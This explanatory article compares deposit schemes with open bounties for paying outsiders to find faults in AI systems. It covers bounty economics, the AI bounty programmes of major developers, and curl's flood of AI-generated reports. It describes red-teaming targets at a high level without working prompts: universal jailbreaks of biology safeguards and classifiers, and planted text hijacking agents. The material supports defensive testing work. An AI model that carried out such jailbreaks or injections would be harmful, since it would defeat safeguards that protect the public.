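# Deposits or open bounties: paying outsiders to find faults in AI systems

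## What is a deposit scheme, and how does it differ from an open bounty?

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs or situations in which an AI system breaks its stated rules or contradicts a claim its developer has made about it. The developer, the organisation that builds the system, usually pays for the search. Employees and contractors do some of the work, and outsiders do some on their own time in the hope of a reward. These outsiders are the testers, whom security platforms also call researchers, hackers or white hats.

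An open bounty is a developer's standing offer to pay for valid reports of faults, which anyone can submit for free. In a deposit scheme, the tester puts down money with each report, gets it back with a reward if the report is valid, and loses it if the report is false. Some sources call the deposit a "stake" and its loss "slashing". Open bounties are more common in software security, and developers of AI systems adopted them from there. Deposits are used mainly on platforms that test cryptocurrency software.

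### One claim, two routes

In a hypothetical case, a developer states that its model refuses every question on a certain list about dangerous pathogens, but a tester finds a wording of one question that the model answers in full. This is a counterexample, a concrete and repeatable case that shows a claim about a system is false. The tester wants to submit the claim that the model answers a question it should refuse.

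Under an open bounty, the developer first publishes its rules, its rewards and a list of the systems open to attack. *Bug Bounty process*, from HackenProof, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, describes the same opening steps for software. A tester who finds a fault writes up the exact wording of the prompt, the version of the model, the answer, and the steps that lead to it. The steps matter most, and *How is the bounty reward determined?*, from the rules for GitHub's own bounty, requires them in writing even when the tester also sends a video.

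The next step is triage, in which someone reads the report, tries to reproduce the fault and ranks it by seriousness. This takes a skilled person's time whether or not the fault is real, and most arguments for deposits start from that fact.

A report may be valid, duplicate or invalid. A duplicate describes a real fault that someone else reported first, and the reward normally goes only to the first reporter. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, count a report as invalid if it is spam, a false positive (a fault that does not exist or has no effect on security) or outside the programme's scope. An invalid report can therefore be honest and accurate. For example, if a developer pays only for a universal jailbreak, which is one method that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole set of forbidden questions,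 it owes nothing for an accurate report of wording that works on a single question.

The adjudicator is whoever gives the verdict. In an open bounty, this is often the developer's own staff. At GitHub, at least two security engineers must agree on the severity and the amount before the company pays. A tester who disagrees with a verdict may be able to dispute it. GitLab's *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)* directs unhappy testers to HackerOne, the platform that hosts the company's bounty, where they can request mediation. If the claim still fails, no money changes hands, but the tester has lost the hours spent on it and the developer has lost the hours spent on triage.

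Under a deposit scheme, a tester making the same claim would first need, say, $100 in their account with the platform. Submission and triage then work as before, but the verdict determines both whether the tester earns the reward and whether they get the deposit back. Cantina, a platform for testing cryptocurrency software, gives an example with a $100 deposit. The tester gets it back if the platform confirms the finding or if the finding is merely out of scope, but loses it if the finding is low-effort or AI-generated. Under those rules, our tester, who had one working jailbreak when the developer wanted a universal one, would get no reward but would get the $100 back.

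In an open bounty, the adjudicator only has to decide whether a claim is valid. Under Cantina's rules, the adjudicator must also decide whether a failed claim was made honestly, which means judging the tester as much as the model.

### Four choices that define a scheme

Deposit schemes differ most in when the tester loses the money. Cantina takes it only for conduct it regards as abusive, and its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* counts exaggerated claims of severity as abuse. Under a harsher rule, the tester loses the money for any invalid report, even an honest one. HackenProof's *Report Submission Requirements* comes close to this, since some of its programmes charge a submission fee and refund it only if the report earns a bounty or is a duplicate. Under the harshest rule, the tester always loses the money. The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, unlocks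 its report form only after the tester burns some cryptocurrency, meaning that it is destroyed and nobody receives it, and the foundation gives no refunds even when the report is correct.

The table shows the difference in money. It assumes a hypothetical $100 charge and $1,000 reward, and leaves out the value of the tester's time.

| Verdict on the claim | Open bounty | Charge lost only for bad faith | Charge lost for any invalid report | Charge always lost |
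|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, first report | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$900 |
| Valid, but a duplicate | $0 | $0 | $0 | −$100 |
| Invalid, in good faith | $0 | $0 | −$100 | −$100 |
| Invalid, in bad faith | $0 | −$100 | −$100 | −$100 |

This choice matters most to honest testers whose reports turn out to be wrong. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Bram Cohen proposes refunding the deposit of anyone who is at all earnest, or charging a non-refundable fee instead if deciding who is earnest causes too many arguments.

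Forfeited deposits can go to the developer, the platform, a charity or nobody. A developer that keeps them earns money each time it rejects a claim. At the extreme, as Cohen points out, a swindler could set up a bounty for a fake project full of holes, keep the payments and never pay a reward. A reader suggested in reply that forfeits might go to charity. Burning the money, so that nobody receives it, also removes the developer's gain from forfeits, but it leaves nothing to give to testers who were right.

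How much it matters who receives forfeited deposits depends on who judges the reports. A developer's own engineers know the system best, but they have a conflict of interest if their employer also collects the forfeits. A platform can judge reports instead, or hear appeals, as Cantina does through mediation when a tester disputes the client's decision. An independent third party is in principle the least likely to have a conflict of interest, but it knows less about the system and so needs more work to check a report.

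A bounty is only a promise to pay, and a tester who has put down $100 may reasonably want a firmer guarantee. HackenProof's *Fee & Payments* requires a company that orders a crowdsourced audit, in which many testers examine its code, to put down a refundable deposit as a guarantee that it will pay. In *Bug Auctions*, the computer scientist Andy Ozment (2004) had proposed much the same arrangement for software, with a trusted third party holding in escrow whatever the developer had publicly committed to rewards. Escrow prevents a developer from failing to pay a reward it admits it owes, but not from denying that it owes one, so it protects testers fully only where someone other than the developer decides whether a reward is due.

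### What the deposit is supposed to do

Cantina gives several reasons for deposits, including spam, low-effort reports and inflated severity. These reasons involve two separate effects, and a scheme may achieve one without the other.

One purpose of a deposit is to keep out people who do not believe their own claims. Under an open bounty, a tester with a report ready loses almost nothing by sending it, so even a report with a one in a hundred chance of being right is worth submitting. Cohen thinks that AI tools have made such reports cheap to produce in bulk, while whoever pays the rewards still bears the cost of evaluating them. Any set of rules has a break-even probability, the chance of being right above which a tester can expect to gain by submitting a claim. Without a charge, that probability is near zero. A deposit that the tester would forfeit on a wrong claim raises it, so unlikely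 claims are no longer worth submitting.

The other effect concerns people who do believe their claim but have not checked it. Laszka and his co-authors have an economic model of software bounties that shows why they might not bother. In the model a tester's gain is

b·Φ·D(t) − W·(t + v)

where b is the average bounty for a valid report, t the time spent looking for faults, D(t) the number of possible faults found in that time, Φ the fraction of them that are real, W the value of an hour of the tester's time, and v the time spent checking the finds before sending them in. Checking time appears only once, with a minus sign in front of it. The tester collects on every real fault by sending in the whole pile unsorted, so the best choice of v is zero. Laszka and colleagues prove this as their first proposition, for a programme with no policy against invalid reports. Real testers have reputations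 and some professional pride, which the formula leaves out, so literal zero is too strong as a prediction. The direction of the incentive is hard to dispute.

If testers lost a deposit on each invalid report, they would have a financial reason to check their findings, because they would save a deposit each time they caught and dropped a false one. Generous refunds make a deposit tolerable to testers, but they weaken this incentive. If the rule refunds all honest errors, a sincere tester who skips the checking loses nothing, and the incentive disappears unless the adjudicator can recognise an unchecked report and is willing to call it low-effort.

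### Where the idea came from

The idea of charging testers is older than the large bounty platforms. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then at Harvard, wanted a measure of software security that buyers could understand. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed the "cost to break", the lowest expected cost to anyone of finding and exploiting a fault in a system. A company could set a lower bound on that cost by offering a reward for every new fault and repairing each one until the reports stopped. If a $1,000 reward then went unclaimed, the company could argue that breaking its product cost at least $1,000.

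A fixed reward risks overpaying for faults that testers could have found cheaply. Schechter (2002), in *How to Buy Better Testing*, therefore designed a market for defect reports in which competition sets the price. In Ozment's account, the reward starts low and rises until someone claims it, then returns to its starting value. Only the first person to report a given fault gets paid, so a tester who waits for a higher reward risks losing it to a rival who reports the same fault first.

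A trusted third party verifies reports, ranks their severity, pays the reward and keeps testers anonymous, so that a developer cannot take a report and then claim to have had it already. Each report must include a working program that exploits the fault, which makes verification quick. The third party may charge testers the cost of handling their reports, to discourage "frivolous" ones. Ozment mentions no refund, so this is a submission fee and not strictly a deposit. The starting reward must be at least as large as the fee, so a tester who reports a serious fault never loses money.

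A tester who reports a minor fault might lose money under any scheme that combines a flat, non-refundable fee with graded rewards. In an example from Ozment, the reward starts at $100 and rises by a dollar an hour (he writes "day", but his sums only work by the hour). Security faults earn the full amount and small quality defects earn a tenth. After ten hours, a tester called Alice reports a small defect and receives $11, a tenth of $110. Ozment leaves the handling charge out of the example, but any charge above $11 would have made Alice lose money on a valid report.

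Ozment noticed that Schechter's market is an auction with one buyer, the developer, and any number of sellers. The price starts low and rises until a seller accepts it, the reverse of a Dutch auction, in which the price starts high and falls until a buyer accepts it. Treating the market as an auction let him use results from auction theory, two of which bear on deposits.

The first concerns turnout. Testers must learn the product and search it before they have anything to sell, and many find nothing. Ozment cites work on auctions in which one additional bidder was worth more to the auctioneer than fine-tuning reserve prices and entry fees. He therefore recommended high early rewards to draw people in, and suggested a lower handling charge for testers who had registered at least three months earlier. The second concerns an assumption behind the standard comparisons between types of auction,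 that whoever runs the auction earns nothing from admitting bidders. Ozment could say that his design met this condition, because the testers' entry costs did not go to the developer, but a scheme in which the developer keeps forfeited deposits does not meet it.

He also conceded in a footnote that an unclaimed reward reflects testers' transaction costs and risks as well as the difficulty of breaking the product. A deposit adds to those costs and risks, so an unclaimed reward is weaker evidence that a system is sound under a deposit scheme than under an open bounty.

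Laszka and colleagues wrote in 2016 that charging testers would keep many of them from submitting, and that nobody had done it for this reason. Cantina, HackenProof and the Ethereum Foundation have since done so, but the risk of deterring testers remains a concern.

Brundage, Avin and colleagues later proposed extending bounties to AI in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). They recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" because outsiders had too little incentive to report such problems and no formal process for doing so. They credited JB Rubinovitz, a co-author, with an earlier exploration of bias bounties.

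Nobody seems to have run an open bounty and a deposit scheme side by side on the same AI system. Any comparison therefore has to rely on evidence from open bounties on AI, from software and cryptocurrency programmes that charge for reports, and from economic models. The first question is whether deposits raise the share of reports that are worth reading, and how many real faults go unreported because testers were unwilling or unable to pay the deposit. The second arises because testers and developers do not want quite the same things from a report, and Ozment listed ways for each side to cheat the other. It is whether a deposit reduces this conflict of interest or just moves money and power to whoever judges the report.

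## What do open bounties on AI systems pay for, and what do they find?

In late 2026, four large developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have standing bounties on their AI systems. Their largest rewards are for security faults, such as a way to take over someone's account or read another user's data. They offer less for harmful outputs, such as an answer that would help someone make a pathogen. Anyone can report a security fault for money, but testers usually have to apply and be accepted before they can earn a reward for a harmful output.

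### Rewards for security faults

OpenAI pays the most. It opened its security bounty in April 2023 on Bugcrowd, a platform that hosts bounties for other companies, and later raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (OpenAI, *Security on the path to AGI*). In November 2026 it raised the ordinary rewards too. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) gives a base reward of up to $30,000 for a critical fault in a core product such as ChatGPT. An exceptional finding can still earn a base of $100,000, and bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

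OpenAI illustrated the change with a fault that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account in one click. According to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*, the reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577. That is 72% above a $30,000 base, and the $172,000 maximum is 72% above a $100,000 base, so OpenAI seems to have applied the same bonuses to both. A reproducible proof of the fault earns only a 15% bonus, and most of the rest presumably comes from bonuses for loyal testers and for joining short campaigns on new features.

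Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's AI assistant, pays more for better reports. A critical fault that lets an attacker run their own code earns $30,000 if the report is good, $20,000 if it is middling and $10,000 if it is poor. The tester has to include an identifier for the conversation, which helps staff assess the report quickly. A poor report of a real fault can therefore cost a tester $20,000, far more than any deposit described so far, although testers still pay nothing for a poor report of a fault that does not exist.

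Microsoft normally pays no bounty for several problems that people often report in chatbots. These include answers in which the model only pretends to have run code, extraction of the developer's hidden instructions to the model, and prompt injections (text that an AI system wrongly treats as an instruction) that affect only the attacker. Microsoft accepts reports of content problems but typically doesn't pay for them either.

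Google opened a dedicated bounty for its AI products in October 2025. It covers Search, the Gemini apps and Workspace, the suite that includes Gmail and Drive. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* give different maximums, probably because only the second includes bonuses. Testers must verify their own reports before sending them.

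Google's programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems (cases where the model does not behave as its developer intended), SecurityWeek reports. Briefly's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists attacks that Google does pay for, including those that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information. A prompt injection can do either, so Google apparently pays for the harm an attack causes rather than for the technique. Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for reports of harmful content. It prefers the feedback buttons inside its products, which also send it the details of the model and the conversation.

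Anthropic's May 2026 policy for its security bounty on HackerOne similarly covers faults in the company's infrastructure and code and excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Testers can report those to Anthropic by email, but it promises no reward. According to Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Launches public bug bounty on HackerOne* (2026), the bounty opened to the public on the same day as the policy, after a private phase.

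### Rewards for harmful outputs

OpenAI has gone furthest towards paying the general public to find faults in a model's behaviour. In March 2026 it opened a public safety bounty for problems that could cause harm but are not security faults in the usual sense (OpenAI, 2026). The bounty mainly covers agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing, sending messages or handling files. Testers can earn a reward by showing that text planted by an attacker hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI also pays for reports of leaks of its proprietary information and of ways around its account restrictions.

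The top reward in OpenAI's safety bounty seems to be $7,500, though that number comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* and is not in OpenAI's own announcement. If the figure is right, the reward is less than a tenth of the security bounty's maximum. Jailbreaks are out of scope, so a tester earns nothing for getting ChatGPT to be rude or to give information that a search engine would also find.

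OpenAI runs a private bounty programme for biology jailbreaks. Its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first tester to find a single prompt that would make GPT-5.5 answer all five of its biosafety questions, starting from a clean chat and without triggering moderation. OpenAI could make smaller awards for partial success but did not promise any.

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the reward to $50,000. The higher reward also applied to GPT-5.5, whose testing period had a few weeks left. In Schechter's view, a developer raises a bounty when nobody will sell a fault at the old price. That may be what happened here, or OpenAI may have wanted more testers. It gave no reason for the increase and did not mention whether anyone had won the original $25,000 reward.

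Anthropic's equivalent is a bounty for universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, which use a written list of principles to decide what content to allow and what to block. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak. Anthropic gives accepted testers a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a version of its latest model with the same classifiers as the public one. The more detailed and accurate the answers a jailbreak gets, the higher the reward.

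Anthropic has raised its maximum bounty with each version of the scheme. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a test of safeguards it had not yet released. The next version, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Anthropic's biology bounty pays for every new universal jailbreak, so a second tester with a different method can also earn the full amount. Under the original rules of its GPT-5.5 biology bounty, OpenAI promised a reward only to the first successful tester. If twenty equally good testers had entered, each could have expected at most $1,250 from the $25,000 main prize, before subtracting the value of their time. A deposit would also have come out of that $1,250.

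| Programme | What earns money | Top reward | Who may enter | Do harmful outputs count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Faults in products and infrastructure | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | No |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 (unconfirmed) | Anyone | Only with a plausible, material harm; jailbreaks excluded |
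| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Yes, on biology |
| Anthropic security | Faults in infrastructure and code | No maximum in the policy | Anyone | No |
| Anthropic model safety | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Yes, on biology |
| Google AI | Security faults and abuse in AI products | $20,000 or $30,000 (reports differ) | Anyone | No |
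| Microsoft Copilot | Security faults | $30,000, more at Microsoft's discretion | Anyone | Not normally |

The tester in the first section, who had a jailbreak for a single question, would earn nothing under most of these programmes. OpenAI might make a small award for a partial win, but only if it had already accepted the tester into its private programme. If a developer kept the deposit for every invalid report, testers could lose money on reports that fell outside its scope, even if they had made no mistake.

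### Faults that no programme wants

For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared twelve systems for reporting faults in AI, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. They found that many bounties focus on traditional security and leave out bias, unfairness and misinformation. Some earlier bounties did pay for such faults. Twitter held one on bias in how its software cropped pictures, and the group Queer in AI held one on harms to queer people.

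OpenAI's safety bounty has narrowed this gap for agents since the survey, but most of it remains. None of the four developers has a standing offer to pay a tester who shows that a model systematically gives worse advice to one group of people. OpenAI comes closest, with a clause saying it will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and it could take a specific step to fix them. A bias that comes from the whole of a model's training data might well fail the second condition.

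Longpre and colleagues also describe Anthropic's model-safety bounty as invitation-only, based on Anthropic's August 2024 announcement. By March 2026, this was only partly true. Anyone can now apply at any time, but Anthropic still chooses whom to accept and invites them through HackerOne.

Even where a programme would accept a fault, testers may not know where to report it. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers had never heard of the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, or did not know which route suited which fault. Reporting forms also vary in length. OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd has seven fields, while the form from MITRE, an American non-profit that collects reports of attacks on AI, has 53. A long form speeds up triage but puts people off, as a deposit does, though it takes up testers' time rather than their money.

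A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, and the researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. A tester who wants all of them to know has to fill in each developer's form. Under a deposit scheme, the tester would also have to pay each developer a deposit, so reporting one fault to four developers charging $100 each would tie up $400. If one of them ruled the fault out of scope and kept the deposit, the tester would have paid $100 to report it.

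In response, the researchers built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI. It accepts every kind of flaw, sorts reports with three yes-or-no questions at the start, and can send one report to many developers and databases at once. Only six fields are required. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had found, but nobody has yet measured whether the system increases reporting or speeds up triage.

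Longpre and colleagues think that too few useful reports reach the right people, so they want to make reporting easier. Cohen thinks that too many useless ones arrive, so he would make people pay a deposit to report. Both could be right, because they are mostly talking about different kinds of report. People have a reason to send a thousand speculative reports when a security fault can earn $30,000, but not when a bias report earns nothing.

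### Attempts and claims

Attempts and claims are easy to confuse when counting what testers of AI systems do. An attempt is one try at making the system fail, such as one prompt typed into a chatbot. A claim is a report that the tester sends to the developer, hoping it will earn a reward. A tester may make hundreds of attempts before making a claim, and most testers never make one.

A failed attempt uses a little of the developer's computing time, but if the model refuses the question, no employee has to read anything. This is why a developer can invite large crowds to attack a model. In February 2025, Anthropic and HackerOne held a week-long public challenge with eight levels against a demonstration model guarded by Constitutional Classifiers. Someone stuck on the first level could keep trying all week without taking up anyone else's time.

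Failed attempts can be useful to the developer, so charging for attempts would mean charging testers for something the developer wants. One purpose of Anthropic's current bounty is to test whether its monitoring detects people trying to break the model, which it can only do if people try. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep all the data that testers submit and use it in safety research.

A person usually has to triage each claim. For a biology question, that person must know enough biology to tell a dangerous answer from a confident but wrong one. A deposit makes sense only when the tester submits a claim, because that is when they ask for someone's attention.

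Software can screen some claims before a person reads them. If it can check whether a prompt has drawn answers to all five questions, the developer can have it reject failures and pass on only the apparent successes. Few claims would then remain, and most would be worth reading. Judging whether an agent's action was harmful, or whether a bias matters, is much harder to automate, so a deposit is more useful for those claims.

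Free attempts can also produce bad claims, because AI systems do not give the same response every time. Under OpenAI's rule, an attack on an agent must work at least half the time to qualify. If an attack really works 40% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times has a 37% chance of seeing five or more successes and concluding that it qualifies. If the tester runs three batches of ten and reports the best, the chance rises to 75%. The tester has done some checking and may sincerely believe the false claim.

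A valid attack can also fail the test by chance. An attack that works 60% of the time meets the rule, but if OpenAI's staff tried it ten times, they would see fewer than five successes in 17% of cases. When OpenAI announced the rule, it did not say how many tries would settle the matter. Under a harsh deposit scheme, luck in a short series of tries would decide whether some testers lost their money. A developer could reduce this problem by announcing in advance that it will run a large number of tries, which is easy when a machine can run them.

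### What the money has bought

The best figures on results come from Microsoft and cover all its products, not only AI. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the company paid more than $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 testers, or about $7,900 per report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. The count excludes reports that did not qualify, so it doesn't show what share of all reports was valid.

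A year earlier Microsoft had paid $17 million to 344 testers. The number of paid testers rose by 63% while the money rose by about 18%, so the average per tester fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000. eSecurity Planet attributes the growth partly to a wider scope that now includes other companies' code, and partly to a sharp AI-driven increase in reports in the second half of the year. Some of these reports were probably worthless, but more people than before found something Microsoft would pay for, which is a reason not to treat the use of AI tools as a sign of a bad claim.

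Zero Day Quest, Microsoft's annual competition to find faults in its cloud and AI products, allows a rough estimate of the quality of submissions. daily.dev's *Microsoft pays $2.3M for cloud and AI flaws at Zero Day Quest* (2026) reports nearly 700 submissions in 2026 and over 80 high-impact faults. About 12% of submissions were therefore high-impact, at an average cost of at most $29,000 each, and probably less, since some of the $2.3 million may have gone to lesser faults. The other 88% were not necessarily invalid, since they may include smaller faults and duplicates. The report's examples, such as exposed passwords and ways for one customer to reach another's data, are ordinary problems of cloud software.

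Microsoft had set aside $5 million for the contest, so more than half was left over. The year before, testers won $1.6 million out of $4 million. Evidently, a shortage of prize money did not limit the number of faults found.

These numbers help to show when bad claims become expensive. If each claim costs c to triage, a share q of claims is valid, and the average reward is b, then a developer spends on each valid finding

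b + c/q

Suppose that triaging each claim takes an hour and costs $100. If only the contest's high-impact faults count as valid, triage costs about $875 per valid claim, which is small next to a reward of up to $29,000. At Microsoft's general average reward of $7,900, triage would cost as much as the reward only if the share of valid claims fell to about 1.3%, or one in 79. For a programme that pays $250 for a minor fault, the two costs are equal when 40% of claims are valid.

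By this calculation, a deposit would save little for a bounty with large rewards and a decent share of valid claims. It would save much more for one that pays small rewards or receives reports in bulk. The calculation leaves out the shortage of engineers who can judge these reports. A company with $5 million for prizes may still have only a few people to read the entries, and a queue of false claims delays the repair of real faults.

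The other developers' figures are less detailed. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that OpenAI had rewarded 209 submissions to its security bounty by March 2025, or about nine a month. Google had paid more than $430,000 for faults in its AI products by October 2025, two years after it first extended its bounties to them. Without knowing how many claims the two companies received, we can't tell whether the rewarded ones were chosen from few or many.

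Even less is public about the current programmes for harmful outputs. Neither OpenAI's announcement of July 2026 nor Anthropic's description of its bounty gives the number of testers, claims or winners. The published terms give only the maximum reward for each universal jailbreak, which is $50,000 at OpenAI and $35,000 at Anthropic. Those amounts exclude the cost of finding, vetting and supporting the testers.

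### Who gets in

The two programmes that pay for jailbreaks buy universal ones only from testers the developer has approved, so neither company has a strictly open bounty on jailbreaks. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and both companies require a confidentiality agreement.

Vetting partly serves the purpose of a deposit, which is to discourage worthless reports. Testers who have applied, waited for an answer and signed an agreement have something to lose by sending rubbish, since the developer can withdraw their invitation. Requiring a $100 deposit as well would probably change little. But vetting favours people with a known employer or a record of earlier finds, and a deposit might let in capable testers who have neither.

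For biology, a deposit could not fully replace vetting, because it can discourage careless claims but cannot show whether the person making them is safe to trust with the material. Anthropic shares its list of harmful questions only with accepted testers and forbids them to pass it on. Somebody who wanted a working method for getting dangerous answers out of a model would willingly deposit $100 to see that list.

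Microsoft pays most of its bounty money outside contests. eSecurity Planet puts live events such as Zero Day Quest at $2.3 million of the $20 million, or about 11%. Still, some of the AI work is not open to everyone. For a month in early 2026, Microsoft limited a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version of its assistant for office software, to participants in Zero Day Quest's live event.

None of the four developers seems to have said publicly that false reports were overwhelming a bounty dedicated to AI systems. Anthropic has prepared for that possibility in its security bounty, whose rules require a working demonstration of every fault and let the company close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. OpenAI's new bonus for reproducible proof would also help against poor reports, although Clubic notes that the company did not explicitly present its changes as a response to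 them.

The clearest case of a bounty overwhelmed by submissions is Google's open-source software bounty, which is separate from its AI bounty. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product faults in the open-source programme until at least early 2027, because it was receiving a growing number of automated submissions and most were invalid, according to ITPro's *‘This pause is due to a significant rise in automated submissions’* (2026). Google advised testers to try its other reward programmes in the meantime. These include its AI bounty, which may now receive some of the same reports.

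## Why do open bounties attract invalid reports, and what has been tried other than deposits?

A flood of invalid reports like the one that closed Google's open-source bounty can happen because sending a report takes far less time than checking it. Turso, a database company, described this difference when it ended its own bounty in May 2026. According to IT Brew's *Is AI decimating the bug bounty industry?*, Turso estimated that a worthless report takes perhaps a minute to generate, while its staff need hours to read, understand and answer it.

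The best record of this problem comes from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has written about its security reports for years. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he estimated that each report occupied three or four members of the security team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl, so one false report could take up all of that time.

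Testers can profit from sending reports that are unlikely to be right. By the time curl's bounty ended, it had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each, as Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). If a report costs the tester $1 in time and computing, it is worth sending whenever its chance of being right is better than one in 1,150. A team that received only reports with those odds would spend at least 1,700 hours checking them for each real fault it found.

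Testers who submit invalid reports aren't necessarily dishonest. Stenberg thinks many of them believe they are helping, because the marketing of AI tools has misled them about what the tools can do. But the money probably affects how they describe their finds. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, curl paid $500 for a minor vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one, and Stenberg blamed the top reward for the number of reports labelled critical.

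### Invalid reports before language models

Open bounties attracted invalid reports long before people could generate them with AI. Before 2016, 34.5% of submissions to Bugcrowd's public programmes and 54% of those to HackerOne were invalid, according to Laszka and colleagues. By HackerOne's own account, its share was about 25% after it introduced rules on testers' reputations and how often they could submit.

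In those years a tester at least had to write the report, and a bad one was usually easy to spot. Language models have made reports less work to send and harder to refute. Stenberg told Computer Weekly (*Vulnerability reports*, 2026) that he now gets long, detailed submissions that look plausible but often turn out to be wrong. One from May 2025 described an attack on curl and included a demonstration program and output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting software as it runs. The supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up. Stenberg admitted spending far too long on the report.

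### curl before it stopped paying

curl opened its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019, and a fund called the Internet Bug Bounty paid the rewards. By September 2025 the project had received almost 600 reports, just under two a week, according to Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*. For most of that time more than 15% of them turned out to be vulnerabilities. Some of the rest described ordinary bugs with no effect on security.

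In 2025 the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities fell below 5%. At 15%, the team had to read about seven reports to find one vulnerability, which took 10 to 80 hours by Stenberg's estimates. At 5%, it had to read 20 reports, which took 30 to 240 hours.

Only about a fifth of submissions in the first half of that year were obvious "AI slop", Stenberg's term for worthless generated text. Most of the failed reports looked as if a person had written them, although he suspected that AI had misled many of those people. He also suggested that earlier testers might have already found the easy faults, in which case the share of reports confirmed would have fallen somewhat even if testers were as careful as before.

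Reports were also arriving faster by the end of 2025. In his email *Daniel's week* of 20 December 2025, Stenberg counted twelve reports on HackerOne in one week. None was a confirmed vulnerability, though some good reports came by other routes. In January 2026, seven arrived within sixteen hours. By then curl had received twenty reports that year, none of which identified a vulnerability, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* (2026).

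Stenberg considered charging for reports, as many people had urged. He called a refundable fee a rather hostile step for an open-source project, and neither curl nor HackerOne had a way to collect one. He also expected trouble with international payments and disputed charges, and thought a fee would deter some people who had found real faults. He dropped the rewards instead, but did not rule out charging later.

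### curl after it stopped paying

curl ended its rewards on 31 January 2026. It also moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub, which makes it harder to tell what effect ending the rewards had. On 4 February Stenberg said that early data suggested ending the bounty might not make much difference. A few weeks later, in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026), he wrote that the number of reports had dropped substantially, but wondered whether senders hadn't found the new address. GitHub's reporting tools did not suit the team, so curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

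Reports then came back in larger numbers than before. Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 11 April 2026 put the rate at a little over double that of 2025, and in *The pressure*, written the following month, he counted more than one a day. The reports were also much better. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), daily.dev's summary of another of his posts, says that 15–16% were confirmed and that nearly all showed signs of AI.

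| Period | Rewards offered? | Reports received | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2024 | Yes | Just under two a week | More than 15% |
| First half of 2025 | Yes | About two a week | About 5% |
| One week in December 2025, HackerOne only | Yes | 12 | None |
| Spring 2026 | No | About seven a week or more | 15–16% |
| One week in November 2026 | No | 8 | None |

The volume of reports did not stay low after the rewards ended, which suggests that money was not the main cause of the high volume. The recovery in quality fits the idea that rewards attract bad reports, but AI tools were improving quickly in the same months. Stenberg's informal poll found the same trend at dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, so better tools probably explain most of the recovery.

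Comparisons with other projects also suggest that money was only part of the cause. Ruby, Node and Rails are open-source projects that also paid bounties, but according to HackerOne's figures for 2025, reports to them stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose sharply. At Stenberg's talk, an audience member described at least a sixfold rise in such reports at a project that had never offered a bounty.

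Some unpaid testers had other reasons to look for faults in curl. AISLE, which sells AI security tools, advertised in a press release (AISLE, 2026) that it had found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release. Publicity can be worth more to such a company than a $1,150 reward. The best-known AI models would probably attract similar volunteers, but a small developer's model might not.

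Stenberg had expected to lose some professional testers when the rewards ended. Perhaps he did, but his *Daniel's week* of 9 October 2026 reported 24 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting release, more than in any earlier release cycle.

### Good reports can also overwhelm a team

The curl team stayed busy even after the reports improved. For each real vulnerability, the team has to write a patch, trace when the fault entered the code and publish an advisory. In the slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that this work takes hours to days per issue and noted that better reports take longer.

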